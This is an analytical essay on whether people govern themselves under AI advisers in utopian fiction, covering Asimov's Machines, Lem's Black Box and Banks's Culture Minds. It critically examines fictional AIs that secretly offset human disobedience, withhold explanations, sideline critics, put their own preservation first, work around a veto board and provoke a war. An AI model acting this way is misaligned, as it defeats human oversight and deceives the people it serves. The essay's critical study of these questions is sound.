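# From AI-advised democracy to benevolent AI rule in utopian fiction

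## Advisers, rulers and the question the stories raise

Many works of utopian science fiction describe a future in which artificial intelligence makes life better and people still vote. Parliaments or councils still sit, and machines advise them or carry out their decisions. These machines understand the economy, and often the citizens, better than any person does. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines draw up plans for the world's economy, and human officials are supposed to follow them. In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation, published from 1987, humans vote alongside artificial Minds far cleverer than they are. Readers disagree about whether the people in such societies govern themselves.

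The disagreement is hard to settle because the usual signs of lost self-government are missing. Suppose a society holds free elections and counts the votes honestly. Its machines never use or threaten force, nobody has staged a coup, and people live longer and better than their grandparents did. For forty years, however, the voters have approved whatever the machines recommended. One citizen says the people govern, since they could vote down any proposal tomorrow. Her neighbour says the machines govern, since anyone can learn next year's policy by asking them instead of waiting for the election. Both have their facts right. Elections, peace and prosperity do not show who is in charge, and neither does the record of agreement, because voters would also approve advice that they had weighed carefully and found good.

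### From information to decision

An *AI adviser* is a system that recommends decisions which people remain formally free to reject. *AI rule* is an arrangement in which a system's judgement settles common matters, whatever the formal procedure is. One system can meet both descriptions, because people may be free under the rules to reject its recommendations while its judgement still produces the outcome. The two citizens above may each be looking at half of the same arrangement.

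Several steps lie between a system that people consult and one that makes the decisions. Suppose a river town has to choose whether to raise flood walls through the centre, dig a basin on farmland upstream, or move the lowest streets. At the *information* step, the system forecasts the water level under each plan and the councillors weigh the plans. The system still has some influence, since the councillors will compare only the plans that somebody thought to model. At the *recommendation* step, the system ranks the plans and puts the basin first. The council can still choose the walls, but a councillor who wants them now has to explain why she disagrees with a system that has a better forecasting record than she does.

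A *default* makes a plan's opponents responsible for stopping it. The basin goes ahead on the first of March unless the council votes otherwise, so its opponents need a majority by that date, whereas previously its supporters needed one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives the familiar example of employers who raise savings rates by enrolling staff in a pension plan automatically and letting them opt out easily, so that nobody loses an option. He also reports that the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler reply to people who find this sinister that any way of laying out choices makes some of them likelier, so somebody has to pick a layout. They are right about that, but it doesn't settle who should pick.

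At the step of *execution*, the council chooses the basin and hands the work to the system, which awards the contracts and opens the gates at night when the river rises. Some of this work is routine, but some is political on a small scale, because opening a gate an hour early floods one farmer's field and spares another's. How much control the council keeps depends on how tightly it wrote the instructions and whether anyone can check the result. At the step of *decision*, the system picks the plan. The council may still meet and vote, but the town would get the same plan if the council stopped.

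These steps are not strictly ordered by how much influence the AI has. A system that only supplies information, to people who have no other source of it, may shape the outcome more than a system that operates the gates under narrow orders. At each step, it helps to ask what people would have to do to get a different result, and how likely they are to manage it. The earlier steps also exist outside fiction. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems.

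### Epistocracy, paternalism and deference

Three older ideas help sort out what might be wrong or right with such an arrangement. The first is *epistocracy*, rule by those who know more, justified by their knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), builds the word from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge. A sailing club that lets only its qualified skippers vote on the safety rules, because they know the sea, is a small epistocracy.

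Dworkin defines *paternalism* as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes they will be better off. Deceiving someone for their own good can also be paternalistic. A doctor who hides a bad diagnosis so that the patient can enjoy a last holiday is acting paternalistically, unless the patient had asked to be spared the news.

*Deference* is adopting an adviser's conclusion without judging the matter oneself. A driver who replaces her brake pads because the mechanic says they are worn has deferred to him.

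Epistocracy and paternalism both begin with somebody who knows better, but either can exist without the other. Estlund compares them in a later chapter, *Epistocratic Paternalism*, arguing that in both cases knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, though the prohibition on doing so is probably not absolute. Suppose a country gives the vote only to people with a degree, and this electorate sets tariffs with the country's bargaining position abroad in mind. The arrangement is epistocratic because the graduates rule on the strength of what they know, but it need not be paternalist because they are not restricting anyone for that person's own good. Now suppose that every adult in another country has one vote, and the majority bans a drug to protect the people who would otherwise take it. The ban is paternalist because it restricts those users for their own sake without their consent,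 but the country is not an epistocracy because nobody there has more power for knowing more.

Deference differs from epistocracy and paternalism in that nobody has to do anything to the person who defers. In the society with the forty-year record, every citizen may have an equal vote, and the machines may have neither a vote nor any power to interfere. The citizens vote as the machines advise because that has always worked. On paper, the result is neither epistocratic nor paternalist. People also defer to mechanics every day and still run their own lives, but a driver can get a second opinion from another garage and will find out fairly soon whether the brakes work. A whole people that relies on one adviser, about matters whose effects take decades to appear, has neither of these checks.

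### Plato's guardians

The idea that those who know should rule goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Plato describes a city under guardians whom their elders choose young for talent and character. The best of them study mathematics and philosophy for years, serve in lesser offices, and take up supreme rule at about fifty. They own no private property and govern out of duty, though they would rather study. Plato designed these arrangements partly to address the suspicion that rulers will look after themselves. He also lets the rulers deceive their subjects for the subjects' own good, so his city is paternalist as well as epistocratic. The political scientist Robert Dahl later used the name *guardianship* for the claim that a specially qualified minority should govern everyone.

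The philosopher Jason Brennan notes on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) that scholars dispute whether Plato meant the scheme seriously, and that a modern epistocracy need not put a small band of philosophers in charge. But the extreme version is the relevant one for machine rulers. Estlund recounts Aristotle's reply to Plato that even the wisest person would decide better in company with the next wisest. Aristotle allowed one exception. If someone were so much wiser than the rest that consulting them would gain nothing and lose a good deal, that person ought to rule. Such people are rare, if they exist at all. Writers of utopian fiction create this case by making the *capability gap*, the difference between what the AI and the people it advises can understand and do, as wide as they like.

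It is clearer who governs in Plato's city than in theirs, because the guardians rule openly and the other citizens do not vote on policy.

### A machine that governs

The modern form of the idea, in which a machine could govern a people without visible coercion, dates from the first years of the computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December the Dominican friar and philosopher Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*, under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. The French group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted the full review in *Règne machinal* (2021).

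Dubarle began with machines that existed or that engineers could foresee: a device that predicts where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a machine that plays chess. All of them, he noted, collect data, solve a set problem and, where necessary, carry out the solution. He then asked whether a machine could do this for a state. It would gather figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population, and calculate how things were likely to develop. Human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities, but the same is true of the flight of an aircraft under fire.

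Dubarle moved from forecasting to governing through the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, which treats situations where each player's result depends on what the others do. He saw government as a game of this sort with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one able to co-ordinate all the parts. It could win by playing well, without violence from outside the game, and leave everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan.

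Dubarle doubted that this would come soon, because people react to results and so change the rules during the game, as the pollsters had just learned from Harry Truman's unexpected victory. As far as he could judge, only two things could make the predictions stable. Either most players would have to be unaware enough of what was happening, with skilled players exploiting or even arranging their ignorance, or people would need enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. He called this a lesson of cold mathematics but offered no theorem, so it is best read as a conjecture in a newspaper, though a fruitful one. The first condition requires deception or something close to it, and the second requires a whole society to defer to one or a few people. Dubarle expected deliberate injustice in exchange for what he called the statistical happiness of the masses. Utopian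 writers keep the goodwill but leave out the injustice, which makes their societies much harder to condemn than his.

Wiener (1950) answered him in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the 1954 revision, he quotes the friar at length and then disagrees about where the danger lies. He writes that the governing machine is far too crude to be frightening as an autonomous ruler. The danger is that some people will use such machines to increase their control over everybody else, or that political leaders will adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. For his purposes, an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs is also a machine, whatever its parts are made of.

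Wiener's reassurance about the crudeness of machines concerned the computers of his day, and a novelist can simply imagine better ones. Another of his arguments applies to those too. He distinguished know-how, the skill of achieving purposes, from "know-what", the ability to settle what the purposes should be, and he thought modern people too ready to accept a machine's decisions without asking about the principles behind them. He used two old stories as warnings. In "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will be just as literal, and Wiener wrote that we should let it decide our conduct only if we have examined the laws of its action beforehand and find its principles acceptable. A machine that can learn is more like the djinnee in the bottle, since nothing obliges it to decide as we would have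 decided, or even in a way that we could accept. Anyone who hands such a machine his choices is still responsible for them. On this view, Dubarle's goodwill does not relieve citizens of responsibility for trusting the machine, and the wider the capability gap, the less able they are to check whether they should have trusted it.

### What a reader can learn from a story

The later history of Dubarle's governing machine is a reason not to read such stories as forecasts. Mathieu Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) treats the machine as a political fiction through which people could imagine what the new computers were for. It also shows how much of the idea came from the France of 1948. Louis Couffignal, who led the country's work on digital calculators, was designing a machine modelled on an office of human clerks, and a computer that administers a nation is a larger version of that office.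 Couffignal's project failed and stopped in 1952. Dubarle had already retreated in 1950, when he wrote that the means of governing scientifically had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about the matter.

In both Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot* (1950) and Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), people accept government by machine after a terrible war. Asimov ends in cautious hope, while in Dick's novel the ruling computer builds flying weapons and people have to destroy it. The shared premise doesn't dictate either ending. Each author chose his own, so neither book is evidence about what such a machine would do.

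A writer can hold some things fixed so that readers can examine the rest. Real rulers who claim to know best are usually mistaken about some things and self-interested about others, so objections to their rule are hard to separate from objections to their mistakes. Asimov's robots obey built-in laws against harming people, and he can make them as wise as he likes. If something still seems to be missing from the society they run, the cause cannot be bad policy. Sims (2016), in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, concludes from Asimov and Dick that the key questions are about control, not competence.

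A single story can also refute a general claim about what must be true. Asimov's "Franchise" (1955) describes an American presidential election in which a computer called Multivac questions one ordinary man and works out the result from his answers. Americans in the story are proud of their free vote. Anyone who thinks elections are enough for self-government has to give up that view or explain why Multivac's election does not count.

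The method has a drawback. An author can assure readers that the machines are kind, and most readers will accept this for the sake of the story. But the citizens in the story can judge the machines only by the parts of their record they can follow and by what the machines tell them about the rest.

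## Asimov's Machines: advice that cannot be disobeyed

"The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Asimov placed it last in *I, Robot*, where it ends the history of robots that the fictional scientist Susan Calvin tells a reporter. The story has little action. An official visits four colleagues, then comes home and talks the matter over with Calvin. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* calls it almost a dramatised essay, and therefore unusually clear about its ideas.

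In 2052, Stephen Byerley is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator, the elected head of a federation that covers the whole Earth. The federation has four Regions, each with a Vice-Co-ordinator and a Machine, a vast computer that plans the Region's economy. The Machines count as robots, so Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics bind them. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The information-systems scholar Roger Clarke recounts that Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov used the Laws to rule those plots out.

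War, famine and unemployment are over. People may still own factories, but they can use them only as the Machines direct. Byerley insists that nobody forces them to, and that they follow the Machines because they know it is the wisest course. The whole planet defers to the Machines with the goodwill that Dubarle had made one of his two conditions for a governing machine.

Lately, however, small things have gone wrong. World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. Byerley worries about them because the Machines should not make mistakes, and he expects war to return if people lose faith in them.

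Byerley has already tried to check the Machines. The research director of the company that builds them told him that no human can inspect one. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps, by which time nobody could follow the result. Byerley then gave the Machine its own steel figures, its answer and the surplus that followed, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

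### Four officials and their Machines

Byerley next visits the four Vice-Co-ordinators, who describe their relations with the Machines quite differently. Ching, in Shanghai, is responsible for the economic welfare of half the people on Earth but calls his job largely a sinecure. He says he represents the Region and gives the administration a centre, while the Machine does all the work. Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region from Nigeria, says that his people feed the Machine data and do what it says, but that it is only a labour-saving device and they could manage more slowly without it. In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska reports that the Machine can only say what will be best for Europe, which is to depend economically on the North. She finds this restful after seven thousand years of war. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, is the only one of the four with training in robotics. He sees the Machine as a tool that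 does the calculation while people keep finding new data and thinking of the right questions. He notes that it cannot yet replace the buyers who judge cotton by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, because the buyers cannot say what they are feeling for.

The four disagree about where the Machines fall on the scale from giving information to making decisions, and their views cover almost all of it. They agree only that a Machine answers the questions people put to it, and according to Calvin, they are all wrong.

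Mackenzie also explains why a Machine is hard to mislead. It checks each new figure against its other data, so if someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to give an answer. Only a large and consistent set of subtle falsehoods could deceive it, and people are not clever enough to make one up.

So Byerley concludes that the Machines give correct answers and that somebody is ignoring them. His suspects belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent being what they call the Machine's office-boy. Its members include five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind the company that ran the Almaden mines. Villafranca, the engineer whose section of the canal caved in, is also a member, as is Vrasayana, whose iodine plant went bankrupt when a more efficient one opened in the same city.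 Byerley thinks they are deliberately doing badly to discredit the Machines. He proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make all applicants for executive and technical jobs swear they are not members. He admits that this means giving up some basic civil liberties and expects the Congress to agree.

Calvin tells him that it won't work. His theory assumes that people can disobey a Machine, and she thinks they cannot.

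### Compensation

Byerley says that a Machine cannot enforce obedience. Calvin agrees but replies that it doesn't need to. When an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine learns how far he tends to stray and in which direction. It then adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience leads to the right result.

This is easy to put in symbols. Let r be the recommendation, f(r) what the executive does when he receives it, and a∗ the result that the Machine is aiming at. An adviser who takes no account of the executive's habits recommends a∗ and gets f(a∗). Calvin's Machine recommends the r for which

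f(r) = a∗

Suppose a steel director cuts every figure the Machine gives him by 10 per cent because he thinks the Machine is too ambitious. If its target is 100 units and it recommends 100, he will make 90. It therefore recommends 111, and he makes 99.9 while believing he has overruled it. If he starts cutting 20 per cent, it recommends 125. In general, if a director always cuts a fixed share d, the Machine reaches a target of a∗ by recommending a∗/(1 − d). If a director choosing between two sites always rejects the one recommended, it recommends the site that is not its target.

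The director is free to reject the Machine's advice, and does so every time. The Machine is therefore an AI adviser by the previous section's definitions. But its judgement still determines how much steel he makes, so this is also AI rule. A long record of agreement between voters and machines does not show who is in charge, and neither does a long record of disagreement if the machines can compensate for it.

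The method works only if the equation has a solution and the Machine can find it. A new director has no record, so the Machine won't anticipate his first few departures from its advice. If a director ignores the advice altogether and always makes 80 units, no recommendation will get him to make 100. The Machine can still act on him through his suppliers and competitors.

A Machine can still compensate, on average, for unpredictable disobedience. Suppose the director cuts each recommendation by anything from nothing to 20 per cent, with every cut in that range equally likely. If the Machine recommends 111, he makes between 89 and 111. The Machine cannot control his output in any one year, but it gets 100 on average. If a hundred directors behave like this independently, most of their departures from the average cancel out and the total is close to the plan. People can defeat compensation on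 that scale only by making choices that do not depend on the recommendation, which amounts to ignoring it.

The other defence is a second opinion. If the director's own engineer estimates the need at 100 and the Machine recommends 111, the tilt is visible. The director also needs a rule to reject any recommendation more than a tenth away from the engineer's figure. Otherwise, if the engineer estimates 80 and the director splits the difference, the Machine can recommend 120 and still get 100. Under the rule, the highest recommendation he will accept is 88, so he makes at most 84. If 100 really was the right amount, his independence causes a shortage.

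An engineer could check the Machine's advice only with a source independent of it, and nobody in the story has one. The four Machines cannot check one another, because each treats the others' results as correct data. After Villafranca's cave-in, the authorities ran his figures through the Machine again, got a different answer from the one he had used, and concluded that he had miscalculated. He protested that the Machine had answered differently the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Nobody produces a record of that first answer, and Ngoma, who tells Byerley about it, cannot find the papers.

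### From human beings to humanity

Because the Machines compensate for disobedience, the Society's disobedience cannot have caused the errors. Calvin instead explains them with the First Law. She argues that the Machines work for everybody rather than for any one person, so for them the Law protects humanity as a whole, and a Machine may not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let it come to harm.

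Under the original First Law, a robot could not ruin Vrasayana to help others. The new Law protects "humanity" instead of "a human being," so a Machine can do so if the harm is small and humanity gains. Somebody also has to decide what harms humanity. Calvin reasons on the Machines' behalf that economic dislocation harms it most, that the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of future dislocation, and that the Machines must therefore preserve themselves first, for our sake. Self-preservation came last among the Three Laws and gave way to the other two, but this argument makes it the Machines' first concern. Byerley accepts the first two steps, the second reluctantly, and Calvin draws the third herself. He objects that she doesn't really know all this. He could also have asked how likely the danger was, since the Society was tiny and Ngoma had just called its members harmless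 crackpots.

If Calvin is right, the Machines made the errors to remove a threat. Vrasayana's Machine allowed a rival plant to open and did not warn him to renovate. He now works in that plant as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility. Villafranca has left the canal. The Northern company is selling the Almaden mines to local Spaniards who, Szegeczowska says, can be better trusted to follow the Machine. The directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry, or soon will. Nobody goes hungry or is imprisoned. Calvin says that a Machine can do a person only the least necessary harm, and only to spare a greater number.

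Asimov makes this look mild by setting it beside Byerley's plan to punish every member for belonging. Byerley, who was elected, is the only person in the story who proposes a purge. But he would have had to put it to the Congress, so the members would have known what was happening and who was responsible. They could have argued, sued or campaigned for his opponent at the next election. Vrasayana believes that he lost to a competitor, so he sees nothing to appeal against.

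Calvin also predicts that if Byerley tries to ban the Society, he will be hampered at every turn. A reader who dislikes the ban may welcome this as they would a court striking down a bad law, but a court has to publish its reasons and works under a constitution that people wrote and can amend. Byerley, the head of the world government in 2052, would be unable to carry out his policy, would never receive a ruling against it, and would not know what was blocking him without Calvin's guess.

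### Why the Machine will not explain

Calvin notices that the Machine refused to admit any explanation to Byerley, but did not claim that none existed or that it could not find one. She thinks it withheld the truth because a Machine must not make people unhappy. In her view, people's pride would be hurt if they learned that the Machines now steer the future as a whole instead of only answering the questions put to them. Withholding the truth for that reason is a gentle form of paternalism.

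The Machines also have a less gentle reason to keep quiet, which Calvin does not give. Compensation works only on people who don't know about it. Suppose the steel director finds out that the Machine raised its true figure of 100 to 111 to offset his habit of taking off a tenth. He still wants to end up a tenth below the true figure, so he now takes off a tenth twice and makes 90. To get its 100, the Machine must recommend 123. If he sees through that as well, it must recommend 137. Before long the recommendations are useless to him, and he will do better to work out his own figures. Even a Machine with no concern for anyone's feelings would need to keep quiet. Asimov's Machines therefore also rely on Dubarle's other condition, ignorance. Most people trust the Machines, which manage the rest by keeping them unaware.

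The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the way Asimov tells the story. Calvin explains all this to Byerley, and five years later to a reporter who says his agency may reach three billion people. If the knowledge really harms humanity, the Machines should have prevented the interview. Perhaps they could not, perhaps they judged that people were ready to hear it, or perhaps Calvin was wrong.

### How much Calvin knows

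Byerley at once tells Calvin that she is guessing, and she agrees that it is "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots". When he later protests that she does not really know, she answers that he must take the chance. By the time she talks to the reporter, the guess has become "all the truth", though nothing in the story confirms it.

The evidence fits more than one account. Byerley thinks the Society's members did badly because they ignored good advice, while Calvin thinks the Machines gave them bad advice, or none. Villafranca swore that he had followed the Machine, and Ching says that the Machine failed to warn Vrasayana, which both support Calvin's theory. But Villafranca had a strong reason to lie, and Ching was reporting on someone else's business. Ching has a more ordinary explanation for the rise in waste in his Region, from about a thousandth of one per cent to something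 under a tenth of one per cent. The yeast industry that feeds the Region has grown twentyfold, and more complicated systems go wrong more often.

Both theories depend on the fact that the people in trouble belong to the Society. Byerley finds this by starting with the troubles and looking for members. He never counts the members who are doing well or the failures that involved no member, so nobody can say whether the pattern is more than chance.

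Calvin's theory is also very hard to refute. Under it, the Machines are serving humanity when they do well, serving it in a way we cannot see when they do badly, and still serving it when they refuse to explain. A Machine that was breaking down would look the same to Byerley, because he cannot open it up and the only expert he trusts has told him that every fault is deliberate.

Just before the story begins, Calvin tells the reporter that she believes Byerley was a robot, though nobody will ever be able to prove it because he had his body atomised. If she is right, Byerley is not human when he cries "How horrible!" on behalf of mankind, and voters twice gave the world's highest office to a machine they took for a person. She asks what difference it would make, since he was a very good mayor. It would make some difference to the voters, who were choosing someone to represent them and could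 not find out whether he was human.

### "It never had any, really"

Byerley objects that if Calvin's theory is true, the Society must be right and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never really had a say, because it was always at the mercy of climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces it did not understand. She says the Machines now understand those forces, and all conflicts can at last be avoided.

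This is partly true. Few people in 1950 had any influence on how much steel the world produced, and voters could not prevent droughts. Citizens never deliberately steered the economy, so it is a mistake to compare the Machines with a past in which they did. If having a say means controlling outcomes, people never had much of one, and they lost less than Byerley feels they did.

But a farmer who cannot control the rain still decides what to sow. Having a say has usually meant a similar choice among the possibilities that circumstances leave open, with the chance to choose differently next time. Byerley himself gives an example at the start of the story, when he lists quarrels that people once thought only force could settle, such as which European powers should control which parts of the rest of the world. Force did not settle that one. Nationalism spread, and the rest of the world "decided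 it could exist quite comfortably all non-European". Mankind had a say there, on a very large scale and in difficult conditions. The rest of his list does support Calvin, since the wars of religion faded because of economic and social changes that nobody planned.

She also treats the Machines as one more force of the old kind, better informed and kinder. But climate does not respond to people's intentions. A farmer who learns how the monsoon behaves can plan around it, whereas the Machines change course to bring anyone who departs from their plan back to where they would have been. People could gradually free themselves from the old forces by learning how they worked, but they cannot do this with the Machines, which keep that understanding to themselves.

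Calvin asks Byerley to choose between the Machines as they are and a return to blind forces and war. He could also have asked for Machines that explain their advice. People who knew what the Machines know about trade and harvests might have had a real say for the first time. Calvin would answer that people would then resist changes that are good for them. She suggests that the Machines may be leading mankind towards a pastoral life, complete urbanisation, a society of castes, or anarchy, and that we would fight any of these because we only know what we are used to. This makes her position much harder to accept. Byerley had thought that the Machines were working out how to reach goals that people already had. Calvin thinks they are choosing the goals, so they now have what Wiener called know-what as well as know-how.

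### Later verdicts, and Lem's black box

Calvin calls the prospect wonderful, Byerley calls it horrible, and Asimov leaves readers to decide, as Deseret News (2026) observes. Readers have disagreed. A course timeline at UC Santa Barbara lists the story as an "optimistic vision of computer-controlled world government". RealClearBooks' *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* finds its silent Machines more unsettling than a robot that could pass for human. A critic on the fan site Asimov Reviews complains of "ennui and helplessness" and notes that Asimov's later novels have no Machine-run Earth, presumably because the Machines eventually decided to switch themselves off for humanity's good.

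Sims believes that Asimov sided with Calvin and accepted the loss of representation and accountability in exchange for peace. He traces this to Asimov's trust in the Laws, which are consistent in a way that human morals are not. The text gives this reading some support, since Calvin has the last word and Byerley has no reply. Sims also says the Machines break the Second Law, the duty to obey, but on Calvin's reading they do not. The First Law always overrode the Second. Once the First covers humanity, the Machines can disregard any order that they think threatens humanity's interests, so the rules that made robots safe for their owners also let the Machines overrule everyone.

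The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central idea as valuable for thinking about the future in his study of science fiction, *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970). He had already explained why he would not want to live under such a system in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long work of speculation about technology that includes a section on the dangers of "electrocracy". The section does not mention Asimov, but it describes a similar arrangement, in which a "Black Box" regulates a country's economy and learns from its mistakes. Nobody knows how the box works, not even its builders.

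Lem's Box forecasts that a growing population will lower the standard of living, so it decides to add a harmless chemical that reduces fertility to the drinking water. It has to keep the plan secret, or people will drink from wells. Lem calls this tendency toward hidden rule "cryptocracy", and has the Box's designers take sensible precautions against it. The Box must announce every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body can stop it. The advisers stop the chemical. After a few such refusals, the Box tries other routes. It encourages late marriage and gives small families financial advantages. Then it notices that births fall wherever people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and promotes the medicine. The advisers test it on animals and find nothing wrong, because it lowers fertility only when a gene it alters meets another gene altered by a popular baldness remedy,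 which the animals have not taken.

Calvin's Machines know what they are doing and keep silent, whereas Lem's Box reports everything it knows. But it knows only that two numbers move together, so requiring it to explain itself gives no protection. Refusing its advice doesn't protect anyone for long either, because the Box treats each refusal as a new condition and works around it. It compensates for disobedience as Calvin's Machines do, but without anyone intending it. Asimov's Machines only give Vrasayana a worse job, while Lem adds that after a century, prosperity may turn out to have brought a short tail on every sixth child, or a duller population, since intelligent people cause a regulator more trouble.

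Lem concedes that his examples are crude, and a defender of Asimov could say that Lem has imagined a worse machine. Calvin's Machines take in human psychology as a whole and could hardly miss the effect of a medicine on births. But the people in the story cannot tell which kind of machine they have. Lem's other objection applies even to the better kind. A regulator may start out with the goals of the society that built it, but the society's goals will change, and the two may then come into conflict. He was happy for such machines to model societies and to solve particular problems too hard for people, but he wrote that the decision itself should always remain in human hands.

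## Banks's Culture: one vote each among far cleverer minds

Decisions in the Culture formally belong to everybody, including the machines. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) describes a loose federation that began with seven or eight humanoid species. Some thirty trillion people live in it, mostly on ships and in artificial habitats, and nobody needs money or has to work.

Politics in the Culture consists of referenda. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If a question concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. People argue beforehand on an open information network, where Banks thinks an individual has the most influence, because a machine usually carries out and monitors the result. The humans involved, who mostly take turns, act as liaison officers and have little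 power to decide anything. One of the few rules the Culture keeps strictly is that the more somebody wants power, the less of it they should have.

On paper, this is more democratic than any existing state. No party or parliament controls which questions reach the voters, and the machines do only what the citizens have chosen. But a Culture starship is a single mind with a body, which limits what the people aboard can usefully vote on. Banks writes that, as a rule, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova or ask for more parkland.

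The ships have some justification for not letting their guests decide the course, since guests don't usually get to vote on where their host goes. But a ship that pretends to listen lets its guests believe they influenced the course, which an open refusal would not. The aside about ships also doesn't cover most people in the Culture, who live in habitats.

### What the Minds do

The most powerful machines are the *Minds*, artificial intelligences that run the large ships and many of the habitats. Banks writes that a Mind is to its ship what a brain is to its body. The ships don't need humans or drones (independent robots of roughly human intelligence) to run them, and he gives both a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

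Most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and may each hold fifty billion people. At an Orbital's centre is the *Hub*, home of the controlling intelligence, which is often a Mind. The Hub runs, or helps to run, transport, manufacturing and maintenance, and serves as switchboard, library and general information point. The critic Alan Jacobs adds in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that all citizens carry a terminal through which they talk to the Mind. The Mind monitors them to make sure they are content, he writes, though they can tell it to stop listening to their conversations.

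A Hub has one vote in a ballot of fifty billion people, so if it governs them, it does so by means other than its vote. It keeps the library where voters look things up, runs the network on which they argue, and carries out their decision. In the terms used for the river town, the Hub handles both information and execution, and only the decision formally belongs to the voters.

Suppose that the Hub also lets people know what it thinks, and that one voter in a hundred simply follows it. If everyone else splits evenly, the Hub's side wins by 500 million votes. If a tenth follow it, the other side needs more than 55.6 per cent of the remaining voters. In general, if a share d of the voters defers to the Hub, its opponents need more than

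0.5 / (1 − d)

of the rest, and once half the voters defer, they cannot win. The Hub doesn't have to campaign for any of this to happen. Banks never describes Hubs that campaign, but he does describe a people who have found for thousands of years that the Minds are usually right.

The inhabitants also depend on their Hub physically. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Chelgrian soldier comes to the Orbital of Masaq' to destroy its Hub Mind. Kirkus Reviews' *Look to Windward* gives the population as about fifty billion. Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) explains that about a tenth of them, or five billion people, would die in the chaos that followed. Later the Mind decides to end its own life, but there is no such disaster because, as Jacobs notes, it first makes sure that its chosen successor will take care of the Orbital. The inhabitants can therefore do without this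 Mind as long as they have another, which, in Jacobs's account, the outgoing Mind chooses.

### Manners and slap-drones

The Culture has no laws. When people behave badly, others stop speaking to them, stop inviting them to parties, or post sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the network. Banks thinks this is usually enough, because people have little reason to steal where nothing is scarce. Murderers are offered treatment and get a *slap-drone*, a robot that follows them for the rest of their lives to make sure they never kill again. People who are violent but have not killed get milder versions.

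The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), finds this a plausible extension of the ankle monitors that courts already use. The drone prevents reoffending, and the prospect of being assigned one deters people from offending in the first place. He also points out that a society with slap-drones has no need for a criminal justice system, so one of the main functions of the state disappears.

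Without laws and trials, the Culture loses some useful things. A law tells people in advance what they may not do, and voters can change it. A trial settles whether the accused broke it. Banks doesn't say who decides that somebody is violent enough to need a slap-drone. The closest he comes is the case of a parent who mistreats a child. People close to the child may then supervise its upbringing, usually with a Mind's help, after a small-scale version of the usual democratic process. If slap-drones work the same way, the neighbours make the decision and the machine enforces it. Their judgement would be only as good as their information, and because everybody carries a terminal, much of that information would come from the machines.

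The slap-drone compares well with the way Asimov's Machines treated Vrasayana, because the person it follows can see it, knows why it is there, and can complain about it, though some people may no longer talk to him.

### Votes and decisions in the novels

The novels contain few ballots. One reader, commenting on Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), recalls a dispute in *Look to Windward* in which two groups argue for centuries over a huge cable-car project on the Orbital. Banks's local votes are meant for questions like this, and the dispute shows that people who have everything still disagree. It is also to the Minds' credit that they let the quarrel go on, since a Hub could have picked a side long before and given everybody excellent reasons. But a Hub loses little by letting people have their way over cable cars, so the example reveals little about what it would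 do when the stakes are higher.

*Excession* (1996) deals with one of those. A black sphere that seems older than the universe appears at the edge of the Culture's space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the response. Meanwhile the Affront, an expanding species that is systematically cruel to its subjects, females and young males, seizes a store of mothballed Culture warships to claim the sphere. Some of the Gang had manipulated the Affront into doing so because they thought it morally imperative to end the cruelty and wanted an excuse for war.

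Damnjanović (2023) writes in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, a study of the Culture's politics, that the Culture makes all its decisions by referenda among those concerned. She concedes in a footnote that *Excession* "somewhat undermined" this, which is an understatement. In that novel, a few Minds try to start a war on a pretext they arranged themselves, whereas the Culture had voted before going to war with the Idirans, an earlier enemy.

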